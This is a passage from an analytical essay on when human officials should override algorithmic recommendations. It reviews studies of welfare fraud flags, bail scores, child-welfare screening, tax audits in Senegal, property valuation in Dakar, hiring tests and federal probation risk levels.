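# Human overrides of AI decisions: when they correct errors and when they let in favouritism, bribery or pressure

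## What an override is and what it can do

An override is a human decision in a single case that departs from a model's recommendation. Courts, hospitals, benefit offices and employers use computed recommendations to help make decisions about individuals, but they usually leave the final decision to a judge, doctor, caseworker or manager. In the public sector, the law often requires this. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, notes that regulation in the European Union and the United States keeps the final decision with a human in most applications. The field uses the word "model" loosely, since some recommendations come from machine learning but many come from scoring formulas that add up points or from ranked lists that software computes by fixed rules.

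Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays a benefit called Universal Credit, and new claimants who cannot cover their bills before the first payment may ask for an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record of the tool, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of these requests before any money goes out. Staff review requests that score above a threshold, according to the magazine *Counsel*. In its fairness assessment of the model, DWP counts 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm*, DWP staff rejected around 7,000 requests over three years that the model had identified as high-risk.

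Suppose an officer phones a claimant whose request for an advance was flagged and learns that she has just moved into a hostel, which is why a dozen other claims share her address. The officer pays the advance. Strictly, a DWP flag is a request for review, but we will treat it here as a recommendation to refuse. A recommendation is the action that the model, score or ranking indicates for the case. The officer's decision to pay is the override. The officer's discretion is her authority to decide by her own judgment, including the authority to override. If she handles 200 recommendations in a month and departs from 10, her override rate is 5%.

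Disagreeing with a model is slightly different from overriding it, because a person can override only a recommendation they have received. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) compared bail decisions in Wisconsin with the recommendations of the PSA, a scoring formula for pretrial risk. A judge who decided without the recommendation disagreed with it in slightly more than 30% of cases. The study also found substantial disagreement in decisions made with the recommendation, which does count as overriding.

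An override can favour the person concerned or harm them. Clearing the flag helped the claimant in the hostel. If the officer had instead refused a request that the model had passed, that override would have harmed the claimant. In the Wisconsin data, the recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so departures from them tended towards leniency. The direction affects detection, because people harmed by an override have a reason to complain, while those who benefit don't. When supply is short, favouring one person also harms another. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) study homelessness services in which a caseworker's override can move a household from emergency shelter into transitional housing, so that another household goes without that place.

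Changing the model's settings is a policy decision rather than an override. If DWP lowered the score at which a request is flagged, it would change the treatment of every later claimant near the line, including people no officer had considered. Repeated overrides can amount to the same thing, since a bail judge who releases everyone scoring just above the cut-off has in effect moved the cut-off for her own courtroom. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) distinguishes a moved cut-off from disagreement about individual defendants by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge who only prefers to release more people will then have the same rate of pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) as the algorithm, while one who disagrees about which defendants are risky will have a higher or lower rate.

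### What a good override depends on

A good override needs a person who has relevant private information, meaning facts about the case that are not available to the model, and who wants the same outcome as the organisation. An override is dangerous when the person has this information but wants a different outcome. Someone who shares the organisation's aim but lacks the information will mostly add noise to the decisions.

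The standard illustration of the knowledge condition comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgment with actuarial tables. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg correctly lowers the forecast to nearly zero.

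Recht's mathematics shows why a person needs extra information, such as the broken leg, to improve on the best rule. Among people with the same recorded data x, let q(x) be the share for whom the event happens. If people with identical data must get identical predictions, and predictions are judged by their average score, then the best prediction for each group depends only on q(x) and the scoring method. A person who sees only x can therefore at best match a rule that has q(x) right. The broken leg helps because it moves this Friday from a large group with a rate of 90% to a small group with a rate near zero.

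An exception arises when the rule has q(x) wrong. Recht points out that populations change faster than prediction rules do, and that medical risk assessments may stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years. Someone who notices that the table is out of date can improve on it without knowing any special fact about the individual.

An official with plenty of private information can still fail the knowledge condition by judging that information poorly. The benefits officer hears the claimant's voice on the phone, which is information the model lacks. But if nervous callers are no more likely to be fraudsters, an officer who refuses them for sounding nervous is mistaking nervousness for a broken leg. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Meehl's test was to count how often a clinician was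 right when claiming that a case was different, regardless of how sure the clinician felt.

The motive condition can fail in several ways. Under favouritism, the officer clears the flag and pays because the claimant is a cousin or a friend of a friend, and she takes no money for it. Under bribery, she decides in exchange for money or another benefit. The bribe is collusive if both sides gain, as when a fraudulent claimant shares the advance with her, and extortive if she threatens to refuse a sound request unless the claimant pays. She does not lack knowledge in any of these cases, and may know that the flag was correct.

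Prejudice is harder to classify because it can be a difference in aims or a failure of knowledge. An officer who refuses foreign claimants because she does not want them to have the money has an aim the organisation does not share. Another officer may share the organisation's aim but sincerely and wrongly believe that foreigners cheat more often. Both refuse the claimant, but better information might change the second officer's decisions and would not change the first officer's.

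Pressure from superiors, politicians, clients, targets or fear of blame can push an officer into a bad override or stop a good one. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, such as a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some evidence for this from real courts, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the recommendation changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. If a release goes wrong, the judge has some protection from blame only when the formula had recommended it.

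People can also depart from a model for reasons that are neither corrupt nor mistaken, because their organisation has two competing aims. Pokharel and colleagues describe frontline workers whose official policy puts the most vulnerable first, while their evaluations reward helping whoever will benefit most. Rambjer found a similar tension in the Swedish Public Employment Service, which uses a statistical profiling tool to recommend support programmes for jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment, but also wants to raise overall employment. When caseworkers deviated from the tool's recommendations, the resulting allocation matched need less closely than the tool's. To test whether the caseworkers were just bad at predicting, Rambjer looked at jobseekers who were denied a programme with the recorded reason that they would probably find work anyway. Those decisions were better than random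 assignment would have been, so she concludes that other aims explain an important part of the deviations. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what those aims are or whether the service would approve of them.

### Counting what overrides do

In an invented example, a model recommends one of two possible answers in each of 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. People override 120 of the recommendations. Half of these were wrong, so overriding them corrects 60 errors, but the other half were right, so overriding them creates 60 new ones. The overrides take staff time and leave the total at 100 errors (100 − 60 + 60), 60 of which now affect different people.

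More generally, if people make n overrides and a share r of them are right, the number of errors changes by n(1 − 2r). So if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

Getting half of overrides right is harder than it sounds, because most of the model's recommendations are correct to begin with. Someone who picked 120 of the 1,000 cases at random would expect to fix 12 errors and create 108, raising the total from 100 to 196. The staff in the example fixed five times as many errors with the same number of overrides and still did not reduce the total. Even perfect detection cannot reduce the total once the number of overrides reaches twice the number of model errors. Here, 200 overrides would at best fix all 100 errors and create 100 new ones. A more accurate model lowers that limit.

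The threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. Let R be the harm from refusing an honest claimant and P the harm from paying a dishonest one. An officer who clears a flag prevents R if she is right and causes P if she is wrong, so clearing flags helps when r is greater than P / (P + R). Suppose a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, because it leaves a household without money for its bills. Then clearing flags helps if more than 25% of the clearances are right, while refusing requests that the model passed helps only if more than 75% of the refusals are right. If the 120 overrides in the example split evenly between right and wrong, the error count is 100 whether they are all clearances or all refusals. But counting a wrong payment as one unit of harm, the public ends up 120 units better off if they are all clearances and 120 units worse off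 if they are all refusals.

Someone has to choose R and P, and the two costs often fall on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives the example of lending, where a default hurts the lender and a wrong refusal hurts the applicant. An applicant would set R higher than a lender that counts only its own losses. Such a lender puts R close to zero, so under the formula it should demand near certainty before letting a loan officer reverse a refusal.

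### Errors that stay out of sight

In the example, 40 model errors went through without anyone changing them. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and its error rate was far above that of tools in clinical use, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in an ordinary clinic. Training may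 not remove the problem. In a randomised trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, but those who received deliberately flawed ChatGPT suggestions still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound ones. Automation bias differs from pressure because the biased reader doesn't notice the error, while a judge under pressure may notice it and keep quiet.

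The tally of 60 good and 60 bad overrides also assumed that someone could look up the right answer in every case. Real offices usually cannot, because they see outcomes only for the cases that someone let through. This is called the selective labels problem, and D'Amour met it while consulting for a microlending company. The company could check repayments to see who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, but it had nothing to check when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems (2025)* describes the same gap in bail, where a detained defendant never gets the chance to miss a court date. It also cites research showing that testing a credit algorithm on approved borrowers gives a wrong picture of how accurate and fair it is for all applicants. A judge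 who wrongly releases someone against the formula's advice may therefore read about it in the newspaper, while a judge who wrongly detains someone will probably never find out. Researchers can partly get around this where cases reach judges more or less at random. Angelova and colleagues use the differences in release rates among such judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, but a single office reviewing its own files has no such comparison.

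These difficulties have led to three positions on how much discretion people should keep. The first is that people should be free to overrule the model, because they know a decisive fact it lacks often enough, and ignoring such facts can do serious harm. The second is that people should follow the recommendation in all but narrowly defined cases, because most overrides are mistakes and some are favours. The third is sceptical of human review altogether, on the view that it often protects no one because the reviewer approves what the model recommends and takes the blame when it is wrong.

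## The case for letting people overrule the model

Supporters of broad discretion point out that officials have to apply general rules to particular people. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials street-level bureaucrats and argued that their daily decisions add up to the policy the public gets. *Street-level algorithms*, a paper that extends his idea to software, gives the example of police officers who choose whether to ticket drivers going slightly over the limit. Drivers learn from those choices how fast they can go in practice, whatever the legal limit is. On this view, the officer who pays the claimant in the hostel is doing an ordinary part of her job, because nobody drafting the policy could have listed every innocent reason for sharing an address.

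A model can use only the facts that someone recorded, so it treats two people with the same record alike even if their situations differ in ways that matter. It can also fail without anyone noticing, because a score computed from bad data looks like any other score.

A single item on a scoring form can leave out relevant context. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in American pretrial services, where officers score defendants before a bail hearing. Virginia's officers use a points formula, and one item asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week or is someone's main caregiver. One officer, who called this item "a convoluted mess", cared whether work gave the defendant's week some structure, not whether the defendant paid tax on it. A defendant with steady cash-in-hand work could count as employed with him and as unemployed with a stricter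 colleague. Virginia lets officers depart from the formula's recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but an officer who interprets the employment item generously can get the same result without recording an override.

### What a person is owed

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues on philosophical grounds that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them.

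A risk score generalises from previous cases. Suppose that 90% of past claimants with a certain record were fraudsters, and the model gives the next claimant with that record a 90% risk of fraud. That may be an excellent forecast, but nobody has yet checked whether she is one of the other 10%. If she is entitled to that check, she is entitled to it even if such checks don't reduce the office's total number of errors.

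One objection is that people generalise too. The benefits officer believes the story about the hostel partly because she has dealt with hostel residents before, so she also relies on past cases, though hers are fewer and less orderly than the model's. A defender of individual justice can reply that the officer can ask a question that no earlier case raised, and then act on the answer. This seems right, but it shows only that the claimant gets a hearing in which new facts can count, not that the officer judges without generalising.

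Binns acknowledges two difficulties with individual justice. It has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, which both require comparing cases. And an organisation that applies human judgment unevenly also distributes individual justice unevenly. For example, an office that reopens cases only for people who complain would give the most careful hearing to those who know how to complain.

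### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best direct evidence that staff can catch a broken model comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on earlier reports. It uses administrative records, including past welfare contact, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health, to produce a score from 1 to 20. If the model predicted a high enough risk that a child would be placed in care outside the home, the worker saw a "mandatory screen-in" label. Even then, the worker could screen the report out with a supervisor's approval.

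The county later discovered a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were well off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the score each report should have had and checked what the workers had done.

Workers declined to screen in 34% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, and 43% of those that carried it only because of an error. They were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, but they still screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled reports.

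Workers did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigations supported these decisions, since after a social worker's visit the county opened a case for more than half of the underscored reports in this band, against 15% of the rest. Workers screened in reports that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk of placement was more than 12 points too low.

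The workers did take the tool into account. After it arrived, they still screened in around 45% of all reports, but the share they screened in among reports the model rated at the mandatory level rose from 58% to 71%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct data. The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the same model would have produced with the right data. It therefore shows that people can notice when a model's inputs are wrong, but not whether they can find the errors of a model that is working as intended.

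The workers had also learned the job before there was a score, unlike new recruits. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool existed. This could just mean that newer workers use the score well. But if catching faults depends on having worked without a score, an agency could lose that ability as experienced staff leave.

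### Racial disparity in the same county

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if Allegheny County had followed the tool alone. The county then sent the team better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the calculations. These are the corrected shares of children screened in, for reports where workers had a choice:

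| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The racial gap in workers' screening decisions was almost the same before and after the tool arrived. Workers therefore prevented an increase in disparity that the tool alone would have caused, but they did not make screening much more equal than it had been. The last two rows differ partly because the tool alone would have investigated more children of both races. But the relative gap would also have been larger. Following the tool, the county would have screened in Black children 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often when workers decided.

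One worker's reasoning suggests how this happened. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account of the research, reports that the worker looked at the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The tool draws on criminal justice records for everyone in the household but cannot determine whether an old conviction is relevant to the current call.

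No one knows whether the children were better off. In the original analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers who used it. With the corrected data, it was 2 points less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which was better. They also point out that it is unfair to grade workers on the outcomes the tool predicts, because the workers were not trying to predict them.

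Human discretion does not always narrow racial gaps. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations of low-risk children. Riley cites studies of American courts in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants.

### Choosing firms to audit in Senegal

In Allegheny County, staff and the tool worked on the same reports, whereas Senegal's tax administration compared inspectors' choices with those of a risk score. Until 2017, inspectors had chosen every firm to audit at their own discretion. In the experiment, they chose half of the annual programme, and the administration used the risk score to choose the other half. A small number of firms were drawn at random for the shorter audits that inspectors do from their desks.

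The score was a transparent formula that did not use machine learning. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built it. They merged firms' tax returns with outside data, including customs records and state procurement payments, and looked for two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a mismatch within one firm's data, such as declared turnover below what its imports and state contracts imply. An anomaly is a difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin. The researchers chose the weights themselves and gave more to discrepancies, because an anomaly may only mean that a firm is badly run. They added up the weighted signs over four years and sent the highest-scoring firms for audit.

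In the latest version of the results, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that audits selected by the algorithm were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits selected by inspectors, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The estimated shortfall has changed a lot between versions. The 2022 draft, which used partial data, found similar evasion rates under both methods, and Brockmeyer (2024), in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, still reported similar amounts of detected evasion. An earlier 2025 version of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* put the shortfall at 89%. The 47% figure replaced it, and Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026) repeat that figure in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) checked the code and data for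 the World Bank and reproduced every main table and figure, so a calculation error is unlikely. But the changes from roughly zero to 89% to 47% show that the result depends on how the researchers handle the data, so we put more weight on its direction than on its size.

Inspectors may also have put less effort into the algorithm's cases. Their spreadsheets marked the outside cases as "New methods", so everyone knew which firms an inspector or a superior had picked. The director general told staff to work through a mixed list in order, but the research team could not enforce this, and inspectors could do their own cases first. An inspector who left one of the algorithm's audits undone was in practice overriding it, without having to record that or give a reason. In the 2022 draft, inspectors were less likely to start the algorithm's cases even when the firms were of similar size. If they also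 put less work into the ones they did start, then some of the missing evasion was there to find, and they missed it because of their attitude to the score.

Still, the inspectors probably knew things the formula could not use. Outside data existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. In the early results, the score was better than the inspectors at picking evaders among firms with such data, and worse among firms without it. We'd expect this if an inspector's knowledge of local businesses matters most where records are sparse.

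The finding on corruption removes one argument for taking the choice of firms away from inspectors, at least in this setting. It does not show that the inspectors were honest. The score changed which firms were audited, but the same inspectors did the audits, so an inspector who wanted a bribe could still ask for one from a firm the algorithm had picked.

### Matching cases to staff in Peru

Officials can also have private information about their colleagues. Peru's environmental enforcement agency has legal analysts who prepare cases against firms suspected of breaking environmental rules. Team leaders used to assign these cases as they saw fit, which often left some analysts with far more work than others. In 2023 the agency tried an algorithm that assigned cases based on their complexity, legal deadlines and each analyst's capacity. It was an optimisation program using parameters the agency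 had set, so again there was no machine learning.

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomised 95 analysts to get their cases either from managers or from an algorithm's lists, and followed 1,405 cases. Analysts assigned cases by managers finished 40.4% of them by the end of the year, and the share was about 5 percentage points lower for those using the algorithm's lists. Fines and appeals showed no detectable difference, so the managers' analysts were not finishing more cases by doing worse legal work.

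Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the gap to managers giving complex cases to experienced analysts, a pattern that the algorithm broke. This is plausible because the agency was hiring dozens of temporary staff and ran the algorithm before it had filled 34 of the posts, so the algorithm was matching cases to people nobody had met. A manager who had since worked with a new analyst could know whether she wrote well or was reliable under time pressure.

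The result is fairly fragile. Without adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, the estimated effect is 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance. With the adjustment it is 5 points, and a test that reshuffles the assignment of analysts gives a p-value of 0.07. The experiment may also overstate how well managers perform, because the algorithm handled some of the analysts and left them fewer than usual to think about.

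In a second part of the experiment, the agency used the same software to show analysts suggested completion dates for some cases, which they were free to disregard. Showing these dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly among cases that managers had assigned. Supporters of discretion can cite this as evidence that an agency can benefit from an algorithm without letting it decide.

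*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), an earlier study by Esther Duflo and colleagues, compared environmental inspections of randomly chosen industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat with inspections of plants the regulator chose itself. Ferreira and Cermeño León group this study with the Senegal experiment as evidence that weakening human judgment can reduce performance when officials hold relevant information. The Gujarat study gives good reason to think that inspectors know something about which plants pollute. But random selection is much easier to improve on than a model's selection, and the study didn't test whether inspectors choose better than a model would.

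### When nobody at the counter can say yes

India's subsidised food rations show how people can be harmed when staff cannot override a system. Many ration shops have to match a customer's fingerprint to the national identity database before they hand over grain. A worn fingertip, a lost connection or an ID not linked to the ration card can stop the sale, even if the shopkeeper has known the family for years. The check involves no prediction, but the family is in the same position as a claimant whose officer cannot clear a mistaken flag.

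In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the introduction of this requirement in the state of Jharkhand. The requirement alone did not reduce the diversion of grain, and it cut the rations of households that had not previously registered an ID. Later reforms used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Diversion then fell substantially, but so did the amount of food legitimate households received.

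A government would understandably be reluctant to let shopkeepers approve sales after a failed match, because a shopkeeper is one of the people who could be stealing the grain, and he could use the exception to record sales that never took place. The harm to excluded households is a strong argument for letting someone approve these sales, but a much weaker argument for giving that power to the shopkeeper.

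### Were the models just weak?

People may have done well in these studies because the alternatives were poor. Allegheny's tool was malfunctioning, Senegal's score was a hand-weighted formula, Peru's program had no information about the people it assigned cases to, and Gujarat had no model at all. Where the algorithm is better suited to the task, officials can do worse than it does. In Dakar, they did worse than a property-valuation algorithm studied by Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) in *Discretion versus algorithms*. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues also did worse than an algorithm.

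We think the objection greatly weakens the evidence from Peru and Gujarat. A program with good data on each analyst's experience and past work might well have matched the managers, and doing better than a lottery is only weak evidence that people would do better than a model.

That objection weakens the Senegal result less. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, partly because the data were limited. A better algorithm cannot detect a cash sale that appears in no record. But this defence holds only while the records are incomplete, and Senegal has been digitising its tax data for years.

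The objection does little to weaken the Allegheny result, because a strong model can also receive wrong inputs. A very accurate model might even make such a fault harder to catch, if staff who have found it reliable for years stop opening the underlying records.

Another weakness is that only the Allegheny study observed people overriding a model's recommendations. In Senegal and Peru, officials and algorithms made separate selections. Officials who choose well from scratch might still choose badly when deciding which recommendations to reject. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that the results could have been different if managers had been able to override the algorithm.

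Binns's argument applies however accurate the model is, since even an excellent forecast generalises from other people's cases. But acting on it sacrifices more accuracy when the model is better, because there are fewer errors for overrides to correct.

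## The case for holding people to the model

Two competent people often decide the same case differently, and one person may decide it differently on another day. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted scatter noise and distinguish it from bias, which is an average error in one direction. Suppose three officials value a house worth 100 at 60, 80 and 100. Their average of 80 is 20 too low, which is the bias. Their average squared error is 667, of which 400 (20²) comes from bias and 267 from the scatter around their average. Telling all three officials to add 20 would remove the bias and leave the noise. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, so it has no noise of this kind, but it can still be wrong about whole groups.

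The American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in the 1970s that experts are good at naming the facts that matter but poor at combining them, so even a formula that just adds up those facts with equal weights often predicts better than the expert. Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl later accepted that there are real exceptions, like Professor Glotz's broken leg, but thought that people who are free to look for exceptions find too many.

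Supporters also cite fairness and corruption. If a claimant's advance depends on which officer answers the phone, she has reason to complain even if every officer is honest. An officer who cannot clear a flag cannot sell a clearance, and a customs officer who cannot change an inspection decision has less to offer an importer in return for a bribe. On this view, an organisation should worry about every step at which a person's choice can change the result, including data entry.

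### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal's tax administration ran its first digital property census in Dakar, mostly between 2021 and 2023. Owners owe a yearly tax based on what their property would rent for, but most rental agreements are informal, so the administration had no reliable record of rents. Knebelmann and colleagues randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, in half. In one half, officials asked occupants about the rent and used their own judgment when the answer was missing or implausible. In the other half, officials entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and a formula combined these with location and built area to predict the value. The officials never saw the prediction, so they could not override it. The researchers also calculated a second set of values for this second half without using the officials' entries.

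Licensed real estate assessors provided the benchmark by valuing 2,289 of the properties in the comparison. The formula was a regression, a simple form of machine learning, fitted to assessors' valuations. Compared with officials' judgment, it cut the average gap between taxed value and market value by 45% when it used the officials' entries and by 56% without them.

The version with the extra features was more accurate on the assessors' own data, but it lost that advantage in the field because officials recorded features wrongly, especially the type of cladding. This supports the worry about data entry, although the cause here was error rather than influence. The version without officials' entries still took the number of floors from the assessors, but the main results held when the researchers left out building height.

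The experiment also measured noise directly. Which official happened to visit explained 34% of the variation in the gap when officials set the values, and 9% when they only entered features.

The errors changed who paid. Owner-occupiers get a reduction on part of the value, so the tax code implies a lower rate for cheap homes than for expensive ones. Officials' valuations reversed that pattern, as these median tax rates show:

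| | Cheapest fifth | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Rate implied by the tax code | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgment | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula without officials' entries | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Bribery does not seem to explain why officials wrote down low values for expensive properties. Researchers showed officials a photograph of an expensive property and asked what it would rent for. The average answer was 31% of the true value, even though nobody could gain from a low answer. The answers implied a tax rate of 1.8%, almost the same as the 1.7% in the census. In the census, officials undervalued expensive properties about as badly when they had not met the owner as when they had. Only 1% of owners in a later survey said that anyone had asked them for a bribe.

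Ignorance is therefore enough to explain the pattern. The evidence does not rule out occasional bribes, but there were fewer opportunities for them than in many tax systems, because a different agency delivered the bills and collected the money.

The officials' lack of knowledge was also hard to correct. Those who saw a fact sheet on Dakar property values did no better in the photograph exercise, and officials did not improve with experience in the field. The researchers had to drop the worst 39% of officials before the rest were statistically indistinguishable from the formula using officials' entries. Adding officials' own valuations to the formula barely improved its predictions, so those valuations contained little useful information that the formula lacked.

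The cheapest fifth of properties is a partial exception. The formulas typically valued these homes more than 20% too high, while officials valued them 17% too low. The formulas' average error was still smaller, but a government may think it worse to overtax a poor household than to undertax it. Officials also did relatively well on cheap homes when they met the owner or the property was rented, since in those cases they could learn something from a visit. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that such a government could leave the cheapest fifth to officials and use the formula without officials' entries for the rest. But it would first have to predict which properties are the cheapest, and the prediction would miss 17% of them.

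The researchers used assessors' valuations both to fit the formula and to judge it, which could have favoured the formula, but the results barely changed when they tested it on properties kept out of the fitting. Formulas fitted instead to survey answers from owners and tenants were still more accurate than officials, though less clearly so, and taxed expensive properties about as lightly as officials did. Much of the gain in fairness between rich and poor owners therefore depended on having good professional valuations. No comparable measure of evasion was available for fitting the score in the Senegalese tax-audit experiment, which may help explain why inspectors did better than the score.

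### Managers who hire against a test

Unlike the Dakar officials, the managers studied in *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) had recommendations they could reject. Fifteen firms introduced a job test for low-skilled service work, such as call-centre jobs, but managers could still hire applicants the test advised against. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. Testing increased how long new workers stayed in the job by about 15%.

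Managers who overruled a hiring test most often ended up with worse workers than managers who did so less often, even with similar applicants to choose from. If they had overruled the test because they noticed something valuable about an applicant, their hires should have been better. In *Who's better at making hiring decisions* (2015), a Boston.com report on the study's data on 300,000 hires, Hoffman attributes the result to managers' overconfidence about what they can learn.

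The 15% gain came from adding a test while managers kept their discretion, so it does not measure the harm done by overrides or the benefit of banning them. The comparison between managers is also an average, so a manager who overrules the test twice a year may be picking out real exceptions even if a colleague who does it every week is not. The study also could not tell for certain which managers had hired against the test, because an applicant who turned down an offer could look the same in the data as one the manager had rejected.

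### Raising risk levels in federal supervision

American federal probation officers use a points formula, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to decide how closely to supervise people on probation or released from prison. It scores 15 items and puts each person at one of four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. An officer can override the level with a supervisor's approval. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017 and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years.

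Officers overrode the formula in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of those overrides raised the level. After the overrides, 17,001 of these people were at the highest level. Police arrested 16.9% of them, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study.

Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a ranking places a random person who is later arrested above a random person who is not. Guessing would score 0.5. Among people for whom officers overrode the formula, the formula's levels scored 0.67 and the officers' levels 0.56.

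Much of that fall reflects a federal policy that allowed officers to move people convicted of sex offences up because of the offence alone. Nearly half of the overrides applied to this group. Officers put 93% of them at the highest level, and accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51 because almost everyone had the same ranking. When officers had to justify the override themselves, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63, which is a better measure of the effect of individual judgment.

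Even these individually justified overrides often picked the wrong people. In about 5,100 of them, an officer raised someone's rating from low to low/moderate. Police later arrested around 8% of this group, a share similar to that for other people the formula had rated low. The share was 21% among people who had the same kind of override but whom the formula itself had rated low/moderate.

The officers' written reasons suggest why. More than half cited something the formula already measured, such as drug problems or criminal history. An officer who raises someone's level for drug use that is already in the score counts it twice.

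Closer supervision may have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues respond that the overall arrest rate was 15% whether they sorted people by original or adjusted level. But the two rates had to match, because both describe the same people under the supervision they actually received. The study therefore shows that the adjusted levels predicted arrests less well, but not how much of the difference was due to supervision.

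In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues summarise, officers lowered more risk levels (144) than they raised (93), and accuracy still fell. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless oppose banning overrides, partly because officers who could not override scores might manipulate them instead. They want officers to override sparingly, and mention that developers have suggested limits of 10% of assessments, or even 2 to 3%.

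### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and needed prison space for violent offenders serving longer terms. It turned to risk assessment to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, as *Assessing Risk* describes. From July 2002, courts across the state used a points formula for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who would otherwise get jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines. Virginia set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter would be recommended for diversion, meaning probation, another sentence without custody or, for some who faced prison, a shorter jail term.

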